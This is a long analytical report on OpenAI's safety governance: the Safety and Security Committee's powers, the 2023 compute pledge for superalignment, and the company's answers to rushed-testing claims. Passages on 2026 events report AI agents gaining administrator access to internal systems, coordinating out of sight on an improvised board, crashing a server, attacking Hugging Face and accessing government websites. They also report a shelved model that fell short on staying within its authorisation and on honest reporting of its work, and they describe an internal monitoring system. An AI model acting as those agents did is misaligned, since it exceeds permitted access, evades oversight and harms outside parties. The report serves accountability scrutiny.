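If an OpenAI employee reports a safety concern, Compliance may pass it to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Former employees had reason to doubt that such a body would act on it, since Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had failed to act after the India tests. A committee that does better needs four things:

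- Members who don't manage the company. The executives who choose a launch date shouldn't also judge whether the model is safe to launch.
- Information of its own. If members know only what those executives tell them, they can't catch an executive who leaves something out.
- Authority to halt a release, not just to advise against it.
- A visible record of using that authority. Without one, outsiders can't distinguish a committee that checks every launch carefully from one that never objects.

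### Ninety days of advice

In May 2024 OpenAI put nine people on the committee. Four were directors: Bret Taylor (the committee's chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five were senior staff, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Six of the nine, including Altman, worked for OpenAI, whose safety the committee was supposed to review.

The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI promised to publish the recommendations it adopted, which left it free to say nothing about any it rejected.

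*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described the committee as a new team under Altman with the same job as the one he had just dismantled. This is a little unfair, since Taylor chaired the committee and the old team, Superalignment, had done research rather than review launches. But Altman's membership was hard to defend, because a committee can question a chief executive without giving him a vote.

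Two outside directors joined during the review: Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, in June, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, on 8 August, less than three weeks before the 90 days ended. OpenAI (2024) said that Kolter's research focused mainly on AI safety and robustness, and that his team had found automated ways to get past the safeguards of language models. He therefore had technical knowledge that the other outside directors seem to have lacked.

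OpenAI announced the results on 16 September. The committee had recommended that it become independent while Altman was still a member. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff experts all left. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. None of the four worked for OpenAI. D'Angelo was one of the directors who had fired Altman in November 2023.

OpenAI said the committee would also oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a launch alone or needed the agreement of the full board, which included Altman. The board had set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

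The first model that OpenAI said the committee had reviewed was o1, which works through problems step by step before answering. OpenAI had already released a preview of o1 when it announced the committee's new powers.

### What followed from the five recommendations

The committee's recommendations covered five areas, and OpenAI said it was adopting them. Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and advocates who opposed OpenAI's later restructuring. The coalition is critical of OpenAI but gives it credit on several points and says where it is guessing. Fortune (2026) described some of the newer security measures, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers outside testing.

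| Area | What OpenAI said in September 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent governance | A committee without managers, able to delay releases | Immediate change of members; agreements with two states added to its powers in 2025 |
| Security | Tighter internal separation of information and more round-the-clock security staff; an industry body for sharing threat information under consideration | In 2026 OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to its internal systems; the company then added monitoring and isolated its training environments further |
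| Transparency | It would "look for more ways" to explain its safety work | It now owes the public a yearly report on its mission, but had not published one by September 2026 |
| Outside organisations | More independent testing; work with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes | In November 2026 four outside organisations began assessments inside the company |
| One safety framework | An integrated framework with clear criteria for launches, which the committee would approve | An update of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, then a second, narrower framework in May 2026 |

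Only the first and last of these were specific enough for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI had done them. OpenAI did the first immediately. The last was to unify its safety rules, but OpenAI now has two published frameworks, though it wrote the second to comply with new laws.

The security row looks worse for OpenAI than it should, because the 2024 plans seem to have been mainly about preventing model theft, and the 2026 break-in came from models OpenAI was testing. The outside assessments are a real improvement, but they came more than two years after the recommendation.

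### Directors checking their own company

All the committee's members also sit on OpenAI's board, so Peters, a journalist at The Verge, questioned how independent the committee could be. Peters contrasted it with the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram and has no Meta directors among its members.

Board committees normally consist of directors, though. An audit committee, for example, counts as independent if its members don't work for the company or have business ties that could sway them. By that standard, removing Altman and the staff experts made OpenAI's committee much more independent. Using directors also has a practical advantage, because a board can hand its own legal authority to a few of its members, while an outside panel would have only the powers that OpenAI gave it in a contract.

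Kolter's ties to the industry seem modest. He attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015, according to Fortune (2025). When he joined the board, he was advising Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. An expert in this field with no such ties would be hard to find.

A more serious worry is that a committee that halted an important launch might face pressure to back down, with billions of dollars of investment at stake. The board that fired Altman in November 2023 was formally independent and had clear authority to fire him, but it reversed its decision under pressure from employees and investors, and three directors resigned. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, concluded that without outside oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", as TIME quoted them.

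### The dispute over non-profit control

The committee was part of the non-profit's board, which has a legal duty to the non-profit's mission of making AGI benefit humanity. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control of the business and turning the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the plan would have left the non-profit with charitable projects in areas such as health care and education, and no explicit role in AI safety.

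In their April 2025 court brief, which the judge declined to accept, the twelve former employees argued that taking control away from the non-profit would violate its mission. Later that month, former employees joined academics and other critics in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The attorneys general were better people to appeal to because they supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change.

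On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed its plan. It would still create a public benefit corporation, but the non-profit would control it. The former employees may have contributed to this change, although the attorneys general probably mattered more. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits it to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general's offices. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, had started her review in October 2024, six months before the former employees' brief.

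The critics got only part of what they wanted. Before the restructuring, the non-profit could direct the whole business. Afterwards it could appoint and remove the new company's directors and had the final say on safety and security, but the company could otherwise run itself. The committee became much more important because it now held most of the non-profit's remaining direct control.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

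In late October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring, in exchange for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with OpenAI, and Delaware published similar conditions. The terms that concern the committee are:

- It stays with the non-profit and gets, by contract, an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
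- It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit a release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings. He receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get on safety.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This also covers what committee members do on the committee.
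- The non-profit must warn California's Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.
- Within a year, a second director besides the chair must serve on the non-profit's board alone.

If a model scores just below the level at which OpenAI's rules require extra protection, managers can argue that they have followed the rules, but the committee can still ask for more data, demand further safeguards or halt the launch. If the company released the model anyway, it would break its contract with the non-profit, and California's Attorney General could take OpenAI to court in San Francisco. In principle, the attorneys general could also step in if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members have a legal duty to the mission.

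These terms bind OpenAI more tightly than anything else it has offered in response to its former employees. It needs California's consent to end the memorandum, whereas it can rewrite its whistleblowing policy at will. The agreement doesn't give employees or the public their own right to enforce it, so enforcement depends heavily on how closely the two offices monitor the company. Their regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders help them do this.

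Outsiders still can't tell exactly how far the committee's power extends. The memorandum refers to the unpublished resolution of September 2024 and to a contract that OpenAI had to give to California, but not to the public. It also doesn't define "safety and security". In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter counted chatbots' effects on mental health as a safety matter. If the contract defines safety that broadly, the committee has a say over many ordinary changes to ChatGPT, but a narrower definition might cover little beyond tests for catastrophic risks.

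Some critics thought the non-profit's control would mean little in practice. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when asked for details on how it would protect the non-profit's independence.

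These critics have a point, because the two boards overlap. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The other three committee members therefore had to ignore shareholders' profits in committee meetings but consider them on most questions in the company's board meetings. That is difficult, even with the training OpenAI must give them every year. Shareholders can also remove directors from the company's board with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any 12 months. A committee member who lost that seat could still serve on the non-profit's board, so investors can't use this power to remove her from the committee.

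The non-profit also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That values the whole company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would bring it to roughly $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain warns that this interest could bias the committee towards fast releases. The risk seems smaller than the one from overlapping boards, since the extra shares go to the non-profit and not to the committee members.

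### Where the committee gets its information

The chair's right to sit in on the company's board meetings is useful, but he learns only what managers tell the board, which may be wrong. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified for Musk's trial that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said this was untrue. That board was separate from the directors' committee, and this is one person's account of a conversation. But if the chief technology officer could be given wrong information about a safety review, a part-time director could too.

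The committee could protect itself by having its own staff, who could read test results and talk to researchers directly. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employed anyone to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research and may not have meant to leave out oversight, but this is a strange way to describe a body that can halt the company's launches.

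Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. The committee can learn a lot from them, and OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. But company managers influence these employees' pay and promotion. One or two analysts who answered only to Kolter would be a cheap improvement. The restructuring agreements already require the company to lend the non-profit the staff it reasonably needs, free of charge.

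### Two formal delays

For more than a year and a half, the public had no evidence that the committee had ever held back a model. On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

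Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee does real work, because a false statement in court would have been risky and company records could prove him wrong. It also partly answers Weissman, who had seen no sign of the non-profit imposing anything on the business.

The passages of Kolter's testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, however, don't name the models or give the dates, reasons or length of the delays. A week's wait for a missing test result and a three-month halt over a dangerous capability would both count as a formal delay. His word "requested" is also ambiguous, since it could be a polite term for an order or describe a request that managers agreed to but could have refused.

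The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's role, which would be a good sign, or that the committee has only asked for delays the company didn't much mind. Outsiders don't know whether the committee has faced the harder test of a delay that costs OpenAI a lot of money or lets a competitor go first.

### Decisions in 2026 and who made them

OpenAI held back several models and training runs in the months after Kolter testified. Most of the public evidence about these decisions concerns managers, so it does not show that the committee was responsible for all of them.

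| Event | What the company did | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before the July attack on Hugging Face | Staff let a cyber evaluation continue, and OpenAI resumed such tests after a server crash | Outsiders don't know whether anyone told it about the warning signs |
| Pause in August | OpenAI stopped some training and evaluation, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August | It was to oversee the investigation of the attack; its part in the pause is unclear |
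| Release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | OpenAI delayed the launch to add safeguards | It had a right to review the model and could have halted the release |
| Pause in late September | OpenAI suspended training and some other work on its most capable models | It could have required such a step, but outsiders can't tell whether it did |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision | CBS News doesn't mention it |

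The attack on Hugging Face is the most troubling case for the committee. Not For Private Gain set out the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and press reports. From 12 May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep apart exchanged messages on an improvised internal board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack.

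Each of these was a decision about safety, and the committee is responsible for overseeing model development as well as deployment. But OpenAI was only testing the models, so the committee's best-known power, to stop a release, would have been used too late. The committee would have needed someone to report the problem while the tests were still running. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, which is appropriate, but the investigation also needs to cover whether anyone told the committee about the problem.

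As far as outsiders can tell, the company itself initiated the August pause. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, after the attack and an early finding that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, and said it would adopt new safeguards and update the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI released the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) called the most capable the company had broadly deployed.

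Fortune reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra for an unspecified time to add safeguards, and had submitted the model to the US government for review. The committee presumably reviewed it too, since its 2025 powers entitled it to. The committee may also have asked for some of the safeguards or for the delay. If so, OpenAI could have gained some credit by saying so plainly.

OpenAI had planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level, so that the safeguards would be settled in advance. According to Not For Private Gain, it hadn't yet done so when it gave Astra that rating. Under the September 2024 recommendations, the committee approves OpenAI's safety framework. It could have insisted that OpenAI finish the rules first, or it may have decided that the safeguards OpenAI was adding were good enough. The committee's reasons aren't available.

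The late September pause came around the time OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed information on the SEC and Census Bureau websites. House Democrats asked Altman to keep the pause until independent oversight existed, so they evidently didn't think a committee of OpenAI directors provided it.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of OpenAI stopping one of its own releases. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Jain explained the decision as an engineer would in a launch review, citing test results and a trade-off between obedience and persistence.

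None of this proves the committee was idle. If managers hold back a dangerous model, the committee has no reason to intervene, and managers may be more careful because they know it could. But a company's decision to shelve a model isn't evidence that its overseers are independent. OpenAI could settle the matter for each launch by stating, in two sentences, when the committee reviewed the model and what, if anything, it required.

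### A new member from outside

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is a former OpenAI researcher who later worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, so his appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, appears to meet the requirement for a second director who serves only the non-profit.

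In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining the board was not an endorsement of the company's safety practices. However, he said he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members were taking the issues.

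His appointment gives the committee a second technical expert, and the chair is no longer the only member without a seat on the company's board, but it doesn't give the committee staff. The assessments that began in November could give the committee information, because Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are examining OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They would help the committee most if the assessors could report their findings to Kolter without going through management first.

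Christiano asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The yearly report that OpenAI promised California, first due around the end of October 2026, would be an obvious place to start. The memorandum only requires the report to show progress towards the mission, so OpenAI could fill it with descriptions of charitable grants. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include when and how the committee delayed models, what staff it has, and what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

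## Accounting for the promised computing power

The Safety and Security Committee can hold back a dangerous model, but making a model safe takes research, which needs a lot of computing power, or "compute". In July 2023 OpenAI promised some of its compute to research on controlling very advanced AI. Although the promise had a number and a deadline, it is one of the hardest of the company's safety commitments to check, because OpenAI left the terms vague and later changed its description of what would count.

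### What Leike and his colleagues said

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, on 5 July 2023. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it expected existing methods to fail because they rely on human supervision, and people can't reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

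The team lasted ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. According to Fortune, Leike wrote on X on 17 May that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. Silicon Republic reported that he wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, in areas from security to societal impact.

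Most of this is a judgement about priorities, which OpenAI's leaders could reasonably dispute. But Leike also wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", a factual claim that the company's records could confirm or refute.

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team's share of the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, never came close to 20%. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control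 a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

All six sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. The fear was reasonable, since OpenAI would not release most former staff from their non-disparagement clauses for another two days. The sources agreed that the team never got near the promised 20%, but they differed on when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped working at the office. His absence left the team without the one member who had enough influence to win arguments about chips. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start, which is compatible with its getting worse later.

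Kahn didn't report how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams. If chips were scarce, it probably refused every team fairly often, but it hadn't publicly promised the other teams' work a fixed share of its computing power.

### The words of the pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice on the same web page. In the introduction, it announced the new team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it gave a fuller version with four terms.

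| Term | OpenAI's words | What they leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "20%" | Whether this is 20% every year or 20% in total |
| Base | "the compute we've secured to date" | Whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not received |
| Period | "over the next four years" | How much has to come in the early years |
| Purpose | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | Which projects count |

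The base is the most important of these terms and the easiest to miss. OpenAI promised a share of only the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its total compute has grown a great deal since then.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 blocks of chips by July 2023 and has 500 by July 2027. The pledge covers 20% of the 2023 amount, or 20 blocks, which would be 4% of the 2027 total. A reader who thought OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute would expect 100 blocks.

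Many people did read it that way. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about the mission taking a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike, the team's co-leader, also left out the limit when he wrote on social media that "20% of compute is not a small amount", a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He probably didn't mean to redefine the pledge, but his omission makes it hard to blame journalists for missing the limit.

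The timing is also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. With the same invented base of 100 blocks, this is how many blocks alignment researchers would have in each year:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total use, in block-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
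| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

If OpenAI meant to provide 20% every year, it had already broken its promise when Leike resigned in May 2024. If it meant to provide most of the promised compute in the last year, the team could have received almost none by then while the company was still on schedule.

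Using the promised compute late could have made sense. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher first and use vast amounts of compute afterwards, and 25 people may not have been able to use a fifth of the company's chips in their first year. But this doesn't explain why managers kept rejecting the team's requests, which were for compute the team thought it could use and were still far below 20%. If OpenAI planned to provide more later, it could also have shown that plan to the people who were supposed to do the research.

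### The answer from Altman and Brockman

Altman first responded to Leike with a short post, writing that "he's right we have a lot more to do" and promising a longer post. The longer post followed on Saturday 18 May, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted it under both men's names, and a forum reproduced it as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*.

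They said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities and had laid the foundations for releasing AI safely, citing GPT-4 as the example. They also said the company needed to keep improving its safety work as models became more capable, and they promised rigorous testing, "world-class security" and research "targeting different timescales".

They didn't mention compute or the 20% pledge. Leike had raised compute the day before, so they must have known about the complaint. They may have thought it undignified to argue publicly with a departing colleague about chip budgets, or they may not have had a good answer. Leike's complaint was that OpenAI didn't give its approach to safety enough resources, whereas the post would have been a reasonable reply to someone who said OpenAI had no approach.

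Kahn noticed that the post emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical work to make future ones safe. That is a legitimate research strategy, and the post listed scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's main topics, among the remaining hard problems. But if OpenAI was moving away from the work it had promised to fund, it should have said what would happen to the compute.

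One sentence in the post did commit the company to something outsiders could later observe. Altman and Brockman wrote that they weren't sure when OpenAI would reach its safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". OpenAI delayed or shelved models over safety in 2026, which counts in their favour but doesn't show whether the company provided the promised computing power.

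### The answer to the senators

In a letter to Altman on 22 July 2024, five US senators asked twelve questions, the first of which was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, they asked for the actual percentage.

Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. He wrote that in July 2023 the company had promised at least a fifth of its secured compute to AI safety over a "multi-year period", and that it was still honouring the promise. He said the pledge "was always intended to apply to safety efforts" throughout OpenAI rather than to a single team. In this passage, he did not say how much compute had been used so far, list any projects or give an end date.

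Kwon's answer changed the four years in the July 2023 pledge to "multi-year", which has no deadline, and superintelligence alignment to "AI safety", which is much broader. The senators had already used the phrase "AI safety", so Kwon may have followed their wording. But he also claimed that the broad meaning was the original one.

He was right about the team, because OpenAI had written in 2023 that the Superalignment team was its "chief basic research bet" and that it expected "many teams to contribute". But the full pledge was for superintelligence alignment, so he was wrong about the purpose. On the same page, OpenAI described the new team's job as separate from its work on making current models like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and disinformation.

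Whether OpenAI keeps its promise could depend on which wording is used. Suppose that by July 2027 it has devoted 12 hypothetical blocks of computing power to superintelligence alignment and another 30 to filters, abuse monitoring and tests of current products. It would be 8 blocks short of the promised 20 under the 2023 wording, but 22 blocks over under Kwon's wording, which counts all 42.

Altman changed the terms again the next day. NDTV quoted him as writing on X that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company". He prefaced this with "as we said last july" but didn't mention that the original pledge covered only compute secured by that date. Taken literally, his version is a far larger promise than the original, 100 blocks instead of 20 in the invented example. He was probably just shortening the sentence. Bloomberg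 also left out the limit when it reported Kwon's letter, so readers of either version would have overestimated the pledge.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, called OpenAI's answer to the senators "straightforward gaslighting". As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood that the promised compute was for the Superalignment team. He also criticized OpenAI for not correcting the common confusion between 20% of its compute and 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023.

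After rereading the full wording, he corrected the first part of this criticism and accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to the team. He still thought that near-term safety work shouldn't count, and that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by denying the team both compute and a plan for when it would get some. However, he conceded that, read literally, the pledge might not require OpenAI to provide any of the compute until 2027.

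The corrected criticism is better than the original because it relies on what OpenAI wrote, not on what people assumed. Others made the original mistake too. In a draft note on Altman's post, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), an X user said the compute was specifically for the effort Sutskever and Leike led. OpenAI's short version of the pledge supports that reading, but the full version doesn't.

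### Where the work went

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was reassigning them. Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had moved them into its wider research division, but Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

One advantage of the change is that alignment researchers who work beside the people training the next model can try their ideas on it early. They may also find it easier to get chips as part of a larger project. But the team's budget had been the only figure that insiders could compare with the promised 20%. With the work spread over several teams, somebody has to decide how much of each team's compute went to superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in counting generously.

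*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on AGI safety had also left by late August 2024. This is one critic's count and depends on whom he included. Rosie Campbell testified in Musk's trial that she left at the end of 2024 after OpenAI had disbanded two of its safety teams, Courthouse News reported.

Zico Kolter gave a more favourable account at the same trial. He described separate groups for safeguards, the Preparedness Framework, alignment, rules for model behaviour and investigations. He said that other teams were doing some of the research of two dissolved groups, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He put the safety staff at about 200, far more than the 25 on the Superalignment team, but most of these groups don't seem to work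 mainly on superintelligence, and a headcount doesn't measure how many chips the researchers get.

OpenAI also created a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 and later disbanded it, moving its seven employees elsewhere. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission. Despite its name, the team was not a successor to Superalignment.

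### A different 20%

In August 2026, OpenAI published a figure for safety compute of about 20%, the same percentage as in its earlier promise. The figure was the compute overhead of a system for monitoring the company's riskiest work, introduced after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not pass this cost on to customers.

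The system first uses detectors that need little compute to examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. When they find something suspicious, they pass the case to increasingly capable AI agents for analysis. OpenAI requires this monitoring for certain training and for evaluations with tools when the models are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* cautioned that the 20% is a share of the compute for the monitored work, not of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, and that it varies a lot with the task.

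This figure doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its pledge, but the computing power used for monitoring could make the pledge easier to meet. If the monitored work uses 100 of the hypothetical 500 blocks, monitoring needs another 20. By Kwon's definition, those 20 blocks alone would equal the full amount OpenAI promised in 2023.

Monitoring is harder to classify under the original wording. The Superalignment team planned to automate the search for problematic behaviour and for problems inside a model, and developing the detectors looks like that kind of research. But OpenAI presented the system as a safeguard for its own training and testing, and running detectors every day is closer to security work than to research. A fair account would list the computing power used to develop the detectors separately from the computing power used to run them.

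### What would settle it

OpenAI's four years end in July 2027. A figure for its progress so far is hard to find, but the company could settle the matter with four:

- The compute it had secured on 5 July 2023, with the unit of measurement and an explanation of "secured".
- The compute it has used on superintelligence alignment in each year since, with a list of the projects it counted.
- The compute it has used on other safety work, as a separate total.
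- The amount it has set aside for superintelligence alignment in the months that remain.

The second figure matters most because OpenAI could otherwise reach 20% by relabelling work it would have done anyway. OpenAI could ask one of the outside organisations already working inside the company, or an ordinary auditor, to check the compute records.

A company may have good reasons to hide how many chips it owns, so OpenAI could publish each figure as a percentage of the July 2023 base and let the auditor see the underlying numbers. Competitors would learn little even from the base by now. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to OpenAI that the company had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion on infrastructure over eight years, so the computing power it had secured by the summer of 2023 is probably a small fraction of what it plans to have.

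## Answering the claims of rushed safety testing

Computing power can at least be counted. "Rushed" is a judgement, and OpenAI mostly answered the charge that it rushed its safety tests in press statements, where a confident sentence can easily pass for an answer. One way to read such a statement is to write down a single claim the critics made, then give each sentence of the reply one of five marks:

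- Denial: it rejects the claim.
- Admission: it concedes some of the claim.
- Evidence: it offers a fact that bears on the claim and that somebody could check.
- Promise: it commits the company to do something about the problem.
- Change of subject: everything else, including true and welcome statements about other matters.

The marks for each sentence of OpenAI's response depend on the claim it answers. A sentence about the hotline is evidence against the complaint that staff had nowhere to take their concerns, but it doesn't address complaints about testing.

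### The statement of 4 June 2024

OpenAI's statement responded to the Right to Warn letter and the press coverage around it. Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) printed its core on 4 June, and Techopedia received a much longer version. Together they quote 21 different sentences. The table compares each one with William Saunders's complaint that OpenAI releases products first and fixes them afterwards.

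| What OpenAI wrote, in short | Mark | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| It is proud of its record and believes in its scientific approach | Change of subject | Too general to check |
| Debate is crucial, and it will keep talking to governments and others | Change of subject | The complaint wasn't about a lack of talks |
| Staff have a hotline and a safety committee | Change of subject | Answers the letter's request for channels |
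| It doesn't release technology until it has the necessary safeguards | Denial | Rejects the complaint directly |
| It spent more than six months aligning GPT-4 before release | Evidence | Outsiders can partly check it |
| It has had Voice Engine, a speech generator, since 2022 without broadly releasing it | Evidence | Anyone could see that it wasn't on sale |
| It has not broadly released Sora, its video generator | Evidence | As easy to check |
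| It was among the first in the industry to call for regulation | Change of subject | Concerns the law, not its own tests |
| It regularly talks to policymakers | Change of subject | Also about the law |
| It has released all former employees from non-disparagement | Change of subject | Answers the complaint about gagging |
| It has removed the clause from its standard exit papers | Change of subject | Also about gagging |
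| Staff can use office hours, the hotline, board Q&A sessions and their managers | Change of subject | Answers the request for channels |
| Former staff may criticise it but mustn't endanger confidential technology | Change of subject | A warning to critics |
| Bad actors could use what they disclose | Change of subject | Supports the warning |
| Staff have a continuing duty to protect the technology | Change of subject | Repeats the warning |
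| The Safety and Security Committee knows of former employees' specific concerns | Admission | Concedes that the concerns exist, not that they are right |
| The committee will review feedback and publish the recommendations it adopts | Promise | Has a 90-day limit |
| Safe systems are critical to its business | Denial | Argues that it has no reason to be careless |
| 92% of Fortune 500 companies use its tools | Evidence | Weak, because customers don't see the tests |
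| They wouldn't subscribe if its models weren't safe | Denial | Depends on the weak evidence about customers |
| It doesn't sell personal information or build user profiles | Change of subject | Concerns privacy |

Twelve of the 21 sentences change the subject, but four of those twelve deal with contracts and reporting channels, which the letter was mainly about. Techopedia may also have asked about privacy and regulation.

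OpenAI claimed in one of those four sentences to have released "all" former employees, which was too strong because it still held some of them to mutual clauses.

The most useful sentence, about GPT-4, holds up fairly well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for the model's flaws in August 2022, about seven months before its release in March 2023. But Daniel Kokotajlo's complaint about Microsoft's tests in India also concerned 2022. If he was right, some members of the public were using GPT-4 while OpenAI was still making it safe, and the length of that work doesn't answer his complaint. The example was also getting old by June 2024. OpenAI had released its newest model, GPT-4o, about three weeks earlier but didn't mention it.

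Voice Engine and Sora are real examples of restraint, but OpenAI chose the examples itself, and holding back two products can't show that it properly tested the ones it released. The argument about customers is even weaker, because a bank can tell whether ChatGPT writes decent e-mails but can't know whether anyone checked if the model could help build a biological weapon.

### One week for GPT-4o

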